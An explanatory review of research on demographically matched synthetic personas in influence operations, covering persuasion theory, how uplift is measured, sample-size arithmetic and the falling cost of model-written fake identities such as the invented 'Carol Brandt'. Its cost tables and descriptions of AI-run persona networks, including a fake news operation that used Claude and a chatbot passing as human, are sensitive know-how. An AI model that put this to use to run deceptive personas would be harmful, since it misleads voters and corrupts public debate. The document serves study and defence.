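# Demographically targeted synthetic personas and how much they add to persuasion

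## What synthetic personas are and why a similar speaker might persuade

A synthetic persona is an invented identity, with a name, a face, a biography and a way of speaking, that somebody presents to an audience as a real person. People ran such identities by hand long before generative AI, which has mainly made them cheaper to produce. A language model can write the posts and replies, an image generator can supply the face, and the operator can choose an age, ethnicity, political leaning or dialect to resemble the intended readers. This resemblance may account for much of a persona's persuasive effect, but that is hard to test because a campaign that invents a similar speaker will usually also change its arguments and the number of messages it sends.

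Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, list the features an operator can choose for a persona: name, profile picture, clothing, accent, regional references, religious symbols and the political events it claims to remember. They study Africa, with Mali and Ethiopia as cases, and describe four levels of automation. At the first, people use AI to draft, translate or vary messages. At the second, people still largely direct networks of personas with distinct identities. At the third, AI agents watch how an audience responds and adjust with less supervision. The fourth, which is speculative, consists of "swarms" of agents that revise their own intermediate goals. As of October 2026 the researchers saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale, and they expect mixed teams of people and models first.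 Local people still have an advantage over models, which handle some African languages and political contexts badly. The resulting factual and cultural errors make a persona easier to spot, though the same gaps also weaken detection software.

Some researchers use "persona" differently. In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) use it to mean a written profile that a language model acts out to stand in for a survey respondent. A set of these stand-ins is a simulated audience, which deceives nobody and is relevant to persuasion only as a cheap substitute for human participants.

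An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it, sometimes by using personas. In the 2016 US presidential election, the Russian-backed Internet Research Agency used thousands of fake accounts that posed as liberal American voters to try to put other liberals off Hillary Clinton (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*). Platforms use the narrower term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for networks of accounts that work together and mislead people about who runs them. The term covers conduct, so a network can qualify without posting anything false. The network can also be domestic. During Uganda's 2021 general election, accounts linked to the government behaved in this way. Facebook suspended them, and Ugandans then lost access to Facebook.

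Reach is the number of real people who see a message. Engagement is the responses a platform can count, such as likes, shares, replies and clicks. Neither is persuasion, since a person can share a post to mock it and a fake account can like a post that no human has seen. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes classic coordinated inauthentic behaviour as a way of getting reach, in which accounts repeat content and inflate its engagement so that the ranking algorithm will show it to more people. A persona can do this without resembling anyone in particular.

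### What an operator can tailor

In an invented example, someone wants an Ohio county to vote down a bond for electric school buses. They create "Carol Brandt", a 61-year-old retired bus driver, to post in a local Facebook group whose members are mostly over 55. The persona's operator can adjust four things.

Her apparent group comes from her name, photograph and stated age. If researchers replace these with the details of "Tyler", 23, and leave the post unchanged, any difference in how much readers change their views is a match effect in the strict sense, meaning the extra persuasion due to the speaker's resemblance to the listener when the message is held constant. A resemblance in age, gender, ethnicity or another group characteristic is a demographic match.

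Carol's writing style can change while her face stays the same. She might write short, dry sentences and use the local nickname for the high school, or she might write like a press officer. The first style would match the target group's.

Carol's life story includes thirty years on the rural route and a January morning when nothing would start. These details make her more like her readers, but they also make her seem to know about buses. If the story persuades them, it is hard to say whether the cause was her similarity to them or her apparent expertise.

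The argument can also vary with the audience. Carol can talk to pensioners about property tax and to parents about batteries in the cold. This is message tailoring, and it doesn't need Carol, since a leaflet could do the same.

Real persuasion attempts seldom separate style matching from message tailoring. Hackenburg and colleagues used a single prompt to have GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, write messages using the language and beliefs of a US political party without naming the party. They expected two separate gains, one because readers would sense somebody like themselves (style matching) and one because the text would recast the issue in the party's own moral values (message tailoring).

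The effects of a persona's parts may not simply add together either. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), a paper on personalised AI agents, describes a taxonomy that sorts chatbots' humanlike cues into identity cues (a name, a gender), verbal cues (small talk, self-disclosure, politeness) and nonverbal cues (typing indicators, emoticons). In experiments, nonverbal cues made a chatbot seem less human when they appeared alone, but more human when they came with a name or a conversational style. Unlike Carol, those chatbots didn't claim to be a retired bus driver, but her cues could well interact in the same way. Her photograph might help a good deal when her posts are chatty but not when they are stiff.

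### Four units of measurement

The standard deviation (SD) is the usual spread of answers in a group. Researchers divide effects by it so that they can compare results from different scales. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), for instance, people chatted by text and then rated how far they trusted their partners. AI partners with a supportive manner averaged 5.57, and contrarian ones 4.87. Ratings within the two groups spread by about 1.5 points, so the gap of 0.70 comes to a bit under half an SD. (The participants could not reliably tell which partners were AI, so tone was moving their trust while the speaker's real nature escaped them.)

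Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. If support for the bus bond rises from 40 to 44 per cent, it has risen by four percentage points, or by a tenth of its starting level.

An odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities. A probability of 40 per cent is odds of 40 to 60, and 44 per cent is odds of 44 to 56. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 1.18. Readers often take such a figure to mean "18 per cent more likely", but the relative increase here is 10 per cent.

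A 95 per cent confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true values that are reasonably consistent with the data. *The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) pooled 53 data sets in which the same message came from a credible or a doubtful source. Immediately afterwards, the credible source had moved people 0.42 SD further than the doubtful one (interval 0.34 to 0.51). If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect; if it is also wide, they are compatible with a large effect too.

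### Why resemblance might help

Wood's (2000) review *Attitude change* sorts people's motives into concern with the self, concern with others and the rewards and punishments they can provide, and the wish to understand reality correctly. Theories of why a similar speaker might persuade rely on different motives from this list, which is partly why they make different predictions about when similarity should persuade.

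The simplest explanation is similarity-attraction. People like those who resemble them, and they tend to go along with those they like. It is less clear why similarity leads to liking. *A meta-analytic investigation of the processes underlying the similarity-attraction effect* (2012) compared two explanations across 240 laboratory studies. In the psychologist Donn Byrne's reinforcement model, agreement is pleasant because it confirms one's own views, and people come to associate that pleasure with the person who agrees. In the information-processing account, people treat similarity as evidence about what the other person is like and draw favourable conclusions from it. The results mostly favoured the second account. Attraction depended on the share of similar traits, how central the shared attitudes were, and how salient the information was.

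If that carries over to personas, a shared age bracket should have little effect by itself, since we can infer little about a person from it, and one point of resemblance in a profile full of differences should have even less. But these were studies of attraction, and it is a further assumption that people who like somebody will also believe them about school buses. Canvassing experiments with human messengers have tested that assumption on real voters.

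Social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, holds that part of a person's sense of self comes from the groups they belong to. A position that "we" hold therefore gives each member a reason to agree that a likeable stranger's opinion doesn't. *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996) argued that people shift their attitudes to align with majorities they value and to set themselves apart from minorities they look down on, when the group matters to how they define themselves. Under similarity-attraction, any resemblance can make a speaker likeable, but social identity theory applies only to resemblances that are part of people's identity. For Carol's readers, being union people or from the east side of the county may be part of who they are in a way that being 61 is not.

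In the experiments in *Party over policy*, participants denied that their political group had influenced them but believed that it would influence other people, especially their ideological adversaries. Asking readers whether a persona's identity swayed them is therefore close to useless, so researchers have to compare groups who saw different speakers.

*Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), a paper on AI job interviewers, reviews work suggesting that people sort AI speakers into "us" and "them" by face, voice and name, as they do with humans, and that users trust humanlike agents from their own group more. However, it also notes that people who identified strongly with their age group rated an older-sounding AI instructor as more credible, apparently because they expect a professor to sound older. A persona that resembles its audience less can therefore sometimes fit its role better.

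Howard Giles and colleagues proposed speech accommodation theory in 1973, after experiments with English- and French-speaking Canadians. It holds that people shift their accent, pace and vocabulary towards a listener whose approval they want, and away from one they want to keep at a distance. Listeners generally think better of speakers who move towards them. Voice makes this effect strong. According to *Disclosure By Design* (2026), listeners automatically treat accent, intonation and emotional inflection as signals of who is speaking, and even crude synthetic voices provoke social reactions such as politeness.

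The theory fits synthetic personas less well than it first seems to. The Canadian listeners warmed to speakers who were visibly making an effort. A persona that poses as a native of the group makes no visible effort for its audience to appreciate, so its dialect works only as one more sign of membership. The theory better fits an AI that drifts towards a user's style over a long conversation.

### When people think hard, and when they don't

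Two dual-process theories describe when a speaker's traits matter. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, people who are able and motivated to think about an issue take the "central route" and judge the arguments, while others take the "peripheral route" and rely on cues such as who is talking. In Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, people put in as much effort as they need to feel confident, and simple rules of thumb are often enough. One such rule, from Chaiken (1980), *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, is that "people generally agree with people they like". Chaiken thought this rule might grow out of a more basic link between liking and similarity. The models differ on some points (the heuristic-systematic one lets rules of thumb and careful reading operate together), but both predict that a speaker's identity matters most to people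 who are thinking least.

In Chaiken's first experiment, students read an interview with a supposed university administrator who either praised undergraduates or insulted them. He then gave two or six arguments for a position most students disliked, such as sleeping much less than eight hours a night. Some students expected to discuss that topic at a later session, and the others expected to discuss a different one. Among those who expected to discuss the same topic, six arguments changed opinions more than two, and the man's likeability made no difference. Among the others, the likeable administrator won more agreement regardless of how many arguments he gave. Chaiken telephoned the students about ten days later, presenting her questions as a campus survey, and found support for her prediction that opinion changes caused by the arguments would last longer than those caused by the speaker.

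Chaiken did not vary similarity, so applying her result to Carol takes an extra step. There is also a rival view. Diane Mackie and colleagues reported in 1990 that people may treat a message from their own group as more worth reading closely. If so, a match between speaker and reader would help a strong argument and might well weaken a poor one.

### Where the theories expect a match to matter

The theories differ first on how the length of an exchange matters. Dual-process theory predicts that a similar speaker helps most when a reader glances at a post for two seconds and has little to go on except the face, the name and the tone. In a long exchange, the reader sees more arguments, and the theory predicts that identity matters less. One experiment with AI-written arguments has tested the dual-process prediction directly. Speech accommodation suggests the opposite, since a conversation gives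 a speaker time to adapt. So does the scenario in the paper on Africa, where Schroeder and colleagues imagine personas that talk with users at length and build credibility over time. Long exchanges also give a persona more chances to get local details wrong, such as the high school's nickname.

For similarity to persuade, the topic has to call up the shared identity. Harry and Feng draw on personality research and on identity economics, which describes how different situations activate different identities and norms in the same person. They are criticizing simulated respondents with fixed traits, but the point also applies to real audiences. A reader of Carol's post may be a woman, a Lutheran, a grandmother and a homeowner. A vote on a school bond probably activates her identity as a homeowner, so a persona who shares only the other three is matched to her on the wrong traits.

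The firmest evidence on speakers concerns the role of prior attitudes, although it covers the speaker's credibility, not their similarity to the audience. In the pooled data of Kumkale and colleagues, a credible source was more persuasive than a doubtful one by 0.75 SD among people who had neither an attitude to the topic nor much knowledge of it. Among people who had both, the advantage was 0.24 SD. This fits the dual-process view. But among people who already held an attitude, the advantage did not reliably depend on how much they knew or whether the issue affected them personally. Low involvement increased the source's influence mainly among people without a prior attitude.

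By extrapolation, a matched persona should have more room to persuade people about an obscure local bond than about abortion. Kumkale and colleagues name an exception. People who want acceptance from the speaker's group may follow the speaker even against their own prior views, because they want to know the group's opinion. This exception fits social identity theory, which on a polarised issue predicts nearly the opposite of the dual-process reading.

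Finally, a style match can hardly persuade by making the speaker seem like "one of us" unless readers notice it. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants correctly identified the party GPT-4 was imitating only 46 per cent of the time. An unnoticed match might still make a text more comfortable to read. The medium also matters. Persuasion textbooks advise that video and live delivery help speakers whom the audience likes and hurt those it doesn't, while print suits people who want to weigh the content. A face and a voice should therefore enlarge any effect of a match, in either direction.

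### How a match can backfire

Listeners consider why a speaker is saying something, and if they conclude that the speaker wants to please them, they have a reason to discount it. A politician who visits a factory in a hard hat and imitates the workers' accent matches their style but may lose votes by doing so. This is consistent with similarity-attraction, because the audience perceives a dissimilar person with a motive.

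Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) offer some indirect evidence. They describe an experiment by Joseph Priester and Petty in which a source took either the position people expected or an unexpected one. The unexpected position made the source seem more trustworthy, and readers then examined the arguments less closely. It follows that a persona gains this extra trust only when it speaks against its apparent group's usual line, and this may be the main benefit of using one. For example, people expect a conservative to attack Hillary Clinton, but are surprised when an apparent liberal does. On this reading, the fake liberal voters of 2016 relied on both resemblance and surprise, and a study that varies only resemblance would miss the effect of surprise.

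The imitation can also read as a stereotype. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that training on human feedback may push a model towards the most common view within a group, so that it understates the differences among, say, Republicans. People tend to dislike being shown a stereotype of themselves, so a persona would then persuade them less the more its operator emphasized the group's supposed traits. The same post might be quite convincing to people outside the group, who wouldn't recognize the stereotype, so pretesting it on them would mislead the operator.

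### Forgetting the speaker

The sleeper effect is a delayed rise in persuasion after people first discount a message because of its source. Psychologists first saw it in research on US soldiers during the Second World War. The opinions of soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film differed more from those of soldiers who had not after nine weeks than after five days. The usual explanation is that people remember the claim but stop connecting it to its dubious source. Later work added that the doubt fades faster than the effect of the message, at least when the reason for doubt comes after the message.

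For decades reviewers doubted that the sleeper effect existed. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled 72 data sets and found that it does exist, under fairly demanding conditions. On average, people who had received a reason for doubt became 0.08 SD more persuaded with time, but groups who had seen no message drifted by the same amount, so this average is weak evidence. The effect was around 0.25 SD when the reason for doubt came after the message and people had also heard the message more than once, cared about the issue, or knew a good deal about it. It practically vanished when the reason for doubt came first. It also shrank when the message had already persuaded people despite the doubt, because there was less persuasion left to recover.

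Readers of a synthetic persona like Carol see her posts for months before the platform announces, if it ever does, that she was a fake. This order is worrying because it is the one in which the sleeper effect appears. The effect was clear after notes stating that the message was wrong (0.22 SD), but when the source merely lacked credibility, even if this was revealed after the arguments, the rise was 0.09 SD, with an interval that included zero. Exposing a persona discredits the speaker without refuting the argument, so it is uncertain which of the two cases it resembles more.

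The idea has since spread to research on corrections. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, an article on warning labels for false news, applies it to a reader who sees a labelled story and later sees it again without the label, perhaps because a friend sent it. The same could happen with personas, since anyone can repeat Carol's anecdote without mentioning her. The experiment in *The continued influence effect and situation models* used the forgetting deliberately, making participants wait 45 minutes before the test so that any passing influence of the source's credibility could wear off.

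Some of the persuasive effect that a well-chosen speaker adds also seems to fade as people forget the speaker. In the data that Kumkale and Albarracín pooled, messages from trusted sources lost 0.21 SD of their effect over time, compared with 0.11 SD for messages with no named source. If similarity works as credibility does, a survey taken right after the message will overstate a matched persona's lasting effect.

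## How persuasion uplift is measured

Persuasion uplift is the extra change in attitude or behaviour that a technique produces over a stated comparison, and an uplift figure means little without that comparison. Suppose people who read Carol Brandt's post in the Facebook group end up six points more opposed to the school bus bond, on a 100-point scale, than people who read nothing. Those six points are the uplift of the whole post over no message.

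### Choosing the comparison

Comparing people who see Carol's post with people who see no post measures its total effect, including the effect of reminding people that there is a vote. Comparing her post with the same post from 23-year-old Tyler measures the match effect, the effect of the apparent author resembling the reader. If the comparison is instead the same post under the name of the committee campaigning against the bond, the difference is what the operator gains by hiding that the author has a stake in the vote. Comparing posts that a model writes for Carol with posts that a paid human writes for her measures the effect of automation, not resemblance.

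Measured uplift can differ greatly within one experiment, depending on the comparison group. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, randomly divided 5,198 online participants into four groups. One group watched a video on an unrelated subject. Another watched a teacher argue that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. The other two discussed that question with a chatbot, which introduced itself as an AI to one group and as a human to the other. Afterwards, support on a five-point scale was 0.363 points higher among people who had chatted than among those who had seen the unrelated video. The chatbot's advantage over the teacher's video was about 0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Introducing the chatbot as a human rather than an AI added 0.00 points.

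The last figure is the most relevant to synthetic personas. Its standard error was 0.033, so the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −0.065 to 0.065. This rules out a benefit from the disguise of more than about 18 per cent of the chatbot's total effect, but not a smaller one. The chatbot pretended only to be human and did not take on the age, ethnicity or politics of the person it was talking to, so the result does not measure the effect of matching those traits.

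Some studies measure uplift against other persuasive material instead of no message. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The control group flipped through information cards that favoured one side, so the reported uplift is what a conversation with an AI added beyond the effect of the cards. If the cards also persuaded people, the uplift over no message would have been larger.

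### Operational uplift

AI companies also use "uplift" in another sense. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines it, in a part about hacking, as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have without it, and breaks it down into speed, scale and depth. This measure, operational uplift, suits hacking well because breaking into a database is already a success for the hacker. It suits persuasion less well, because a post written faster with AI still has to reach readers and change their minds.

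One of Anthropic's cases shows how far uplift in output can differ from uplift in persuasion. A French advertising agency used Anthropic's model, Claude, to write and rewrite news for about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Most of what Anthropic examined drew little observable engagement from real people. Anthropic placed the operation in the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which grades influence operations by how far their content spreads. The gain in output was very large for a single account, but nobody measured whether readers changed their opinions. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, also accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns and treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

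### The crossed design

The simplest test of a match is to show people over 55 the same text from Carol or from Tyler. It has an obvious weakness, which is that Carol may just be better at this than Tyler. Her photograph may be friendlier, or her name may sound more trustworthy to everybody. The remedy is to cross two audiences with two speakers. Call the over-55s audience A and the under-35s audience B, and call Carol speaker a and Tyler speaker b. "Ab" then means the average change among older readers who saw Tyler's version. The match effect is

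Match effect = ½[(Aa − Ab) + (Bb − Ba)]

Here are some invented results, in points of added opposition to the bond compared with people who read nothing:

| | Carol (a) | Tyler (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Over-55s (A) | 9 | 4 |
| Under-35s (B) | 6 | 5 |

Carol is 5 points ahead among older readers and 1 point ahead among younger readers. A researcher who tested only older readers might attribute the whole 5-point lead to her age. The formula gives a match effect of ½[(9 − 4) + (5 − 6)] = 2 points. Carol's general appeal raises the first difference and lowers the second by the same amount, so it cancels when we add them. How easily each audience changes its mind also cancels, because each subtraction compares scores from the same audience. Reversing the second difference gives Carol's general advantage, ½[(9 − 4) + (6 − 5)] = 3 points. By this calculation, 3 points of her 5-point lead among older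 readers come from her general appeal and 2 come from the match.

The 2 is an average over both audiences, so it can hide a difference between them. The table would contain the same four numbers if Carol's general advantage were only 1 point, older readers gave 4 extra points to a speaker of their own age, and younger readers gave none.

The design also limits the persona. Both speakers must use the same text, but a 23-year-old cannot claim thirty years on the rural route, so the researcher has to cut the story or give each speaker one of equal weight. Either way, the study tests a less detailed Carol than the one in the Facebook group. The number of speakers matters too. If older readers like Carol for a reason unrelated to her age, such as her resemblance to a popular local newsreader, the formula will count that as an effect of matching age. Researchers can guard against this by using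 several older and several younger speakers, but not by recruiting more readers.

The formula compares a matched speaker with a mismatched one, so it also can't show whether matching increases persuasion or mismatching reduces it. In the table, matched readers moved by 7 points on average and mismatched readers by 5. If an unsigned post also moved readers by 5 points, matching helped. If it moved them by 7, matching added nothing and mismatching reduced persuasion, so an operator could do just as well with a persona of no particular age.

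Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, included that middle condition in two experiments on charity appeals, though they tailored the text and not the speaker. American participants (658 in one experiment, 642 in the other) each saw six posts asking for donations and could share out a ten-cent bonus. Some posts matched the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some matched a person with a contrasting profile, and some were generic. In the first experiment, the matched posts raised no more money than the generic ones, and the mismatched posts raised less. In the second, a matched post drew 13.7 per cent of the bonus on average, a generic one 11.1 per cent and a mismatched one 11.0 per cent. If the researchers had compared only matched with mismatched posts, both experiments would have seemed to show a benefit from tailoring.

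### How many people a study needs

Small match effects take very large samples to detect. Suppose that N people take part and half of them hear a matched speaker. The standard error of the difference between the halves is then 2/√N SD. By convention, researchers call a result significant at the 5 per cent level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. They also usually want 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of getting a significant result if the effect is real, and for this the true effect must lie a further 0.84 standard errors out. So the effect d has to equal 2.80 × 2/√N, and rearranging gives

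N ≈ 31.4 / d²

The required sample is about 3,100 people for an effect of 0.10 SD, 12,600 for 0.05 SD, and 34,900 for 0.03 SD. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample. The crossed design needs no more people than the simple one, since everyone in it still hears either a matched or a mismatched speaker.

If the true match effect is 0.05 SD, a study with 400 participants and a standard error of 0.10 SD will reach significance only about 8 times in 100. Any significant estimate will be at least 0.196 SD in size, nearly four times the true effect. If journals publish only the significant results, readers will see large match effects that mostly reflect chance. A null result from the same study is hardly more useful, because its confidence interval extends about 0.20 SD either side of the estimate.

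It is much harder to test whether similarity matters more for some people than for others. Detecting a 0.05 SD difference in the match effect between two halves of a sample takes about 50,000 people, four times as many as detecting an overall match effect of that size.

Asking people's opinions beforehand reduces the sample a study needs, because much of the variation in their later answers already existed. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts the required sample by 64 per cent, from 12,600 to about 4,500. Chen and colleagues made this kind of adjustment. Without it, their comparison of the two chatbot groups, which together had perhaps 2,600 people, could have reliably detected a difference as small as about 0.11 SD.

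Another way is to show every participant every version. Caffier and colleagues did this, and calculated by simulation that 750 people would give them about 85 per cent power to detect a small effect. But this design measures something somewhat different. Their participants had ten cents to divide, so each cent given to one charity left a cent less for the others. The experiment measured which of six posts raised the most money when they appeared together, and a different post might raise the most when shown alone. The design works less well with personas, because a reader who sees Carol and Tyler make the same point in the same words will probably guess what the experiment is testing.

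### Reach, attention, effect and persistence

In an experiment, everybody sees the message because the researcher shows it to them. Chen and colleagues, following the political scientist John Zaller, point out that a voter must receive a message before accepting it. We can split the process further and multiply four quantities: reach, the share of those reached who read the post (attention), the share of readers who change their minds (effect per person), and the share of those changes that last (persistence).

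Suppose the committee opposing the bond posts under its own name. The Facebook group doesn't allow campaign posts, so only 2,000 people see the post elsewhere. A quarter of them read it, 2 per cent of the readers change their minds, and half of those changes last until the vote, which makes five votes. The persona Carol posts the same text inside the group, where members take her for a neighbour and pass it on, and 20,000 people see it. With the other three rates unchanged, she wins fifty votes. An experiment that showed the two versions to randomly chosen readers would correctly find no difference in persuasion, because the persona won the extra votes by getting past the group's rules and reaching ten times as many people.

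Resemblance could also affect attention, if people stop scrolling when they see a face like their own. An experiment that requires participants to read the post won't measure this effect either.

An operation may not be trying to change beliefs. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, introduce research at Clemson University that followed fabricated stories about Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy from social media into Google searches. They describe Russian operations as mostly trying to change what people talk about. If a reader searches for a false story and then disbelieves it, the operation would fail on an attitude scale, but the people who planted the story might well be satisfied.

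Getting people to receive a persuasive message is usually the expensive part. Chen and colleagues paid Meta $199.74 for advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. That is $3.63 per conversation, compared with about 5 cents to run the model. They assumed that 5 per cent of these people would change their minds for good, as in their follow-up survey, which gives a cost of $74 per persuaded voter. Two other ways of recruiting people lowered this to $53 and $48. They estimated $100 per persuaded voter for an ordinary video advertisement.

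The comparison with video depends heavily on how much of the video's effect would persist outside the survey. Real viewers pay less attention than survey participants, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts to estimate this share. The median estimate was 14 per cent, but the researchers cautiously used the lowest, 1 per cent, and applied no discount to the chatbot. At 14 per cent, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

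### When personas cost almost nothing

The parts of a persona, such as its posts, have become very cheap to produce. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) used press reports of wages and quotas at Russian propaganda firms to estimate that a post written by a person cost about 44 cents. A post written by a language model cost between 0.06 and 2.4 cents at the time. If a person checked each machine-written post, the saving over human writing was at most about 70 per cent.

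A biography costs even less. *MetaPersona* (2026) generated a thousand full backstories for simulated survey respondents for about $8.52, less than a cent each. A new account usually needs a phone number that can receive a confirmation message, and The Jerusalem Post puts the typical price of a throwaway number at under 30 cents. *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds* (Min, 2025) reports prices from 8 cents. According to the University of Cambridge, whose researchers track this market, verifying an account for use in the US or the UK is almost as cheap as in Russia, while SIM costs and photo ID rules keep prices high in Japan and Australia. Having an AI agent act on a website can add to the cost. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026), agents that completed an online survey in place of a human participant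 cost from $0.04 to $1.81 per run.

The account, biography and posts for a persona that publishes 100 machine-written posts cost $1.31 in total, at 30 cents for the account and a cent each for the biography and every post. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the posts reach 500 people, a fifth of them read the posts, 0.1 per cent of those readers change their minds and half of the changes last, the operator gets an average of one lasting change of mind for every twenty personas, at a cost of $26.20.

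| Who writes the posts | Cost of one persona | Cost per lasting change of mind |
|---|---|---|
| A person | $44.31 | $886 |
| A model, with a person checking | $13.51 | $270 |
| A model alone | $1.31 | $26 |

An effect of one reader in a thousand is too small to justify paying a human writer, but it looks attractive when a model writes the posts. However, the table understates the operator's costs because it leaves out managers' pay and the cost of replacing suspended accounts. Musser also warns that running accounts and finding channels may cost more than writing. Most importantly, the table assumes 500 viewers. If only five people see the posts, the bottom figure rises to $2,620.

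If matching Carol's age to her audience raises the effect from 0.1 to 0.11 per cent, the cost per change of mind falls from $26 to $24. A campaign that uses human canvassers needs a bigger match effect to break even, because it has to find and assign the right people, whereas Carol's operator only has to type "61" instead of "23". Detecting this gain on an evenly split yes-or-no vote would take about 785 million participants. Operators can therefore have good reason to match personas to audiences even when no study could show that matching works, and their doing so is very weak evidence that it does.

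### Common faults in the evidence

Many experiments change the identity and the argument together. Caffier and colleagues asked writers to fit a post's tone, language and message to its audience, so the gain in their second experiment could have come from any of the three. Chen and colleagues used a chatbot that posed as a human and composed its own replies, so both its wording and its stated identity varied between conversations. To separate the effects of identity and argument in Carol's case, a researcher would need four versions of the post, one for each pairing of Carol or Tyler with the property tax or battery argument.

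Asking people how persuasive they find a message is easier than measuring whether it persuaded them, but their ratings are a poor guide to its effect. Chen and colleagues criticize OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when it assessed its o1 model, and cite research showing that they rarely correlate with a message's actual effect. The donation experiments did find a moderate correlation between ratings of persuasiveness and the money given, 0.34 in one experiment and 0.38 in the other. But in the second experiment, tailored posts raised more money than generic ones, even though participants rated the AI's generic posts 4.94 out of 7 and its tailored posts 4.93.

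Reviews that pool studies have this problem too. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) covers seven studies whose outcomes include attitude change, intentions, compliance, support for a policy and perceived effectiveness. An average of these outcomes has no clear meaning for someone who wants to know how many votes would change.

Engagement is a worse proxy for persuasion than ratings are. In the donation experiments, likes and dislikes correlated with donations at only 0.26 and 0.31, even though they came from real people with no reason to pretend. On a live platform, an operator can buy likes and dislikes. In a 2025 test described by the Small Wars Journal, testers bought fake engagement on seven major platforms and received more than 100,000 interactions from over 30,000 inauthentic accounts. Anthropic found a commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters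 whose dashboard let the user set how many artificial views each target should get, and one request was for a million.

Researchers sometimes count persuasion techniques instead of measuring their effects. Akbulut and colleagues recorded how often a model used manipulative tactics and, separately, whether people changed their beliefs or behavior, for example by committing money. The frequency of the tactics did not reliably predict these changes. By the same reasoning, the number of demographic details in a persona's profile measures the operator's effort rather than the persona's effect on people.

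Automated tests, in which another model usually acts as the audience or judge, raise further doubts. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, adapted nine published tests and ran them on the same fifteen models. Seven models came first on at least one test, and the average rank correlation between the reliable tests was only 0.25. Part of the disagreement arose because some models refused the more manipulative tasks and scored zero for them, so a low score could reflect either unwillingness or inability to persuade.

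Finally, most of these measurements stop too early. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot's advantage over the unrelated video fell from 0.363 to 0.206 points in five weeks. On the question about tuition itself, it fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5. To find out whether a match effect lasts, a follow-up has to include the mismatched groups too and allow for people who don't come back. Of the 5,198 participants, 3,412 answered the later survey. At that rate, a study that needed 12,600 people at the end would have to start with more than 19,000.

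## Experiments with human messengers

Most of the evidence on demographically matched speakers comes from studies of real people, such as canvassers, health educators and doctors. Researchers can't change a real person's age or race between conversations, so they have to compare different people, who also differ in other ways. This makes the effect of matching harder to isolate than it would be with invented personas. However, some listeners in these studies faced real decisions, such as whether to let a stranger prick their finger for a blood sample.

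### Reviews of speakers and audiences

Wilson and Sherrell (1993), in *Source effects in communication and persuasion research*, pooled experiments that varied who delivered a message. Among studies with significant results, the choice of speaker explained 9 per cent of the variance on average, equivalent to a gap of roughly 0.6 SD between two equal groups. Leaving out the other studies inflates this average. A study of 100 people, for instance, would count only if the speaker explained about 4 per cent of the variance or more. Expertise had the greatest effect, at 16 per cent, so similarity had a smaller one, but averages that exclude null results are a poor guide to the size of the difference.

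Durantini, Albarracín and colleagues (2006), in *Conceptualizing the Influence of Social Agents of Behavior Change*, asked who is best at delivering HIV-prevention programmes. They reviewed 166 programmes that tried to increase condom use, and recorded whether the educators were likely to share the audience's gender, ethnicity and age. The rises in condom use, in SD, were as follows:

| Audience | Trait compared | Educator likely similar | Educator dissimilar |
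|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly women | Gender | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Mostly men | Gender | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Mostly Black | Ethnicity | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Mostly white | Ethnicity | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Mostly 21 or under | Age | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Mostly over 21 | Age | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Durantini and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in power. Women, Black people and teenagers often have less access to knowledge and support, so they may pay more attention to who is offering it.

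However, nobody assigned the educators at random. The table compares different programmes, and planners who send a man to teach a women's group may run a worse programme in other respects. The pattern survived statistical controls for content and setting, but its size is hard to believe. In 33 randomised trials with an untreated control group, the programmes raised condom use by only 0.06 SD. Among women, the gap between similar and dissimilar educators was 0.36 SD. Matching the educator can hardly add six times what a whole programme adds, so most of the gap probably reflects other differences between the programmes.

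Some closer comparisons that Durantini and colleagues cite found no effect of matching. In a study of African American teenagers, matching the group leader's ethnicity to theirs made no difference. In Project RESPECT, a multi-site trial with 32 counsellors, a demographic match predicted neither who completed the counselling nor who caught a new infection.

Durantini and colleagues' review also tested five possible steps between an educator's similarity to the audience and condom use, including attitudes, knowledge and practical skills. Only a change in norms, meaning what people believe others expect of them, linked the two, and only among women and Black audiences. This is roughly what social identity theory would predict.

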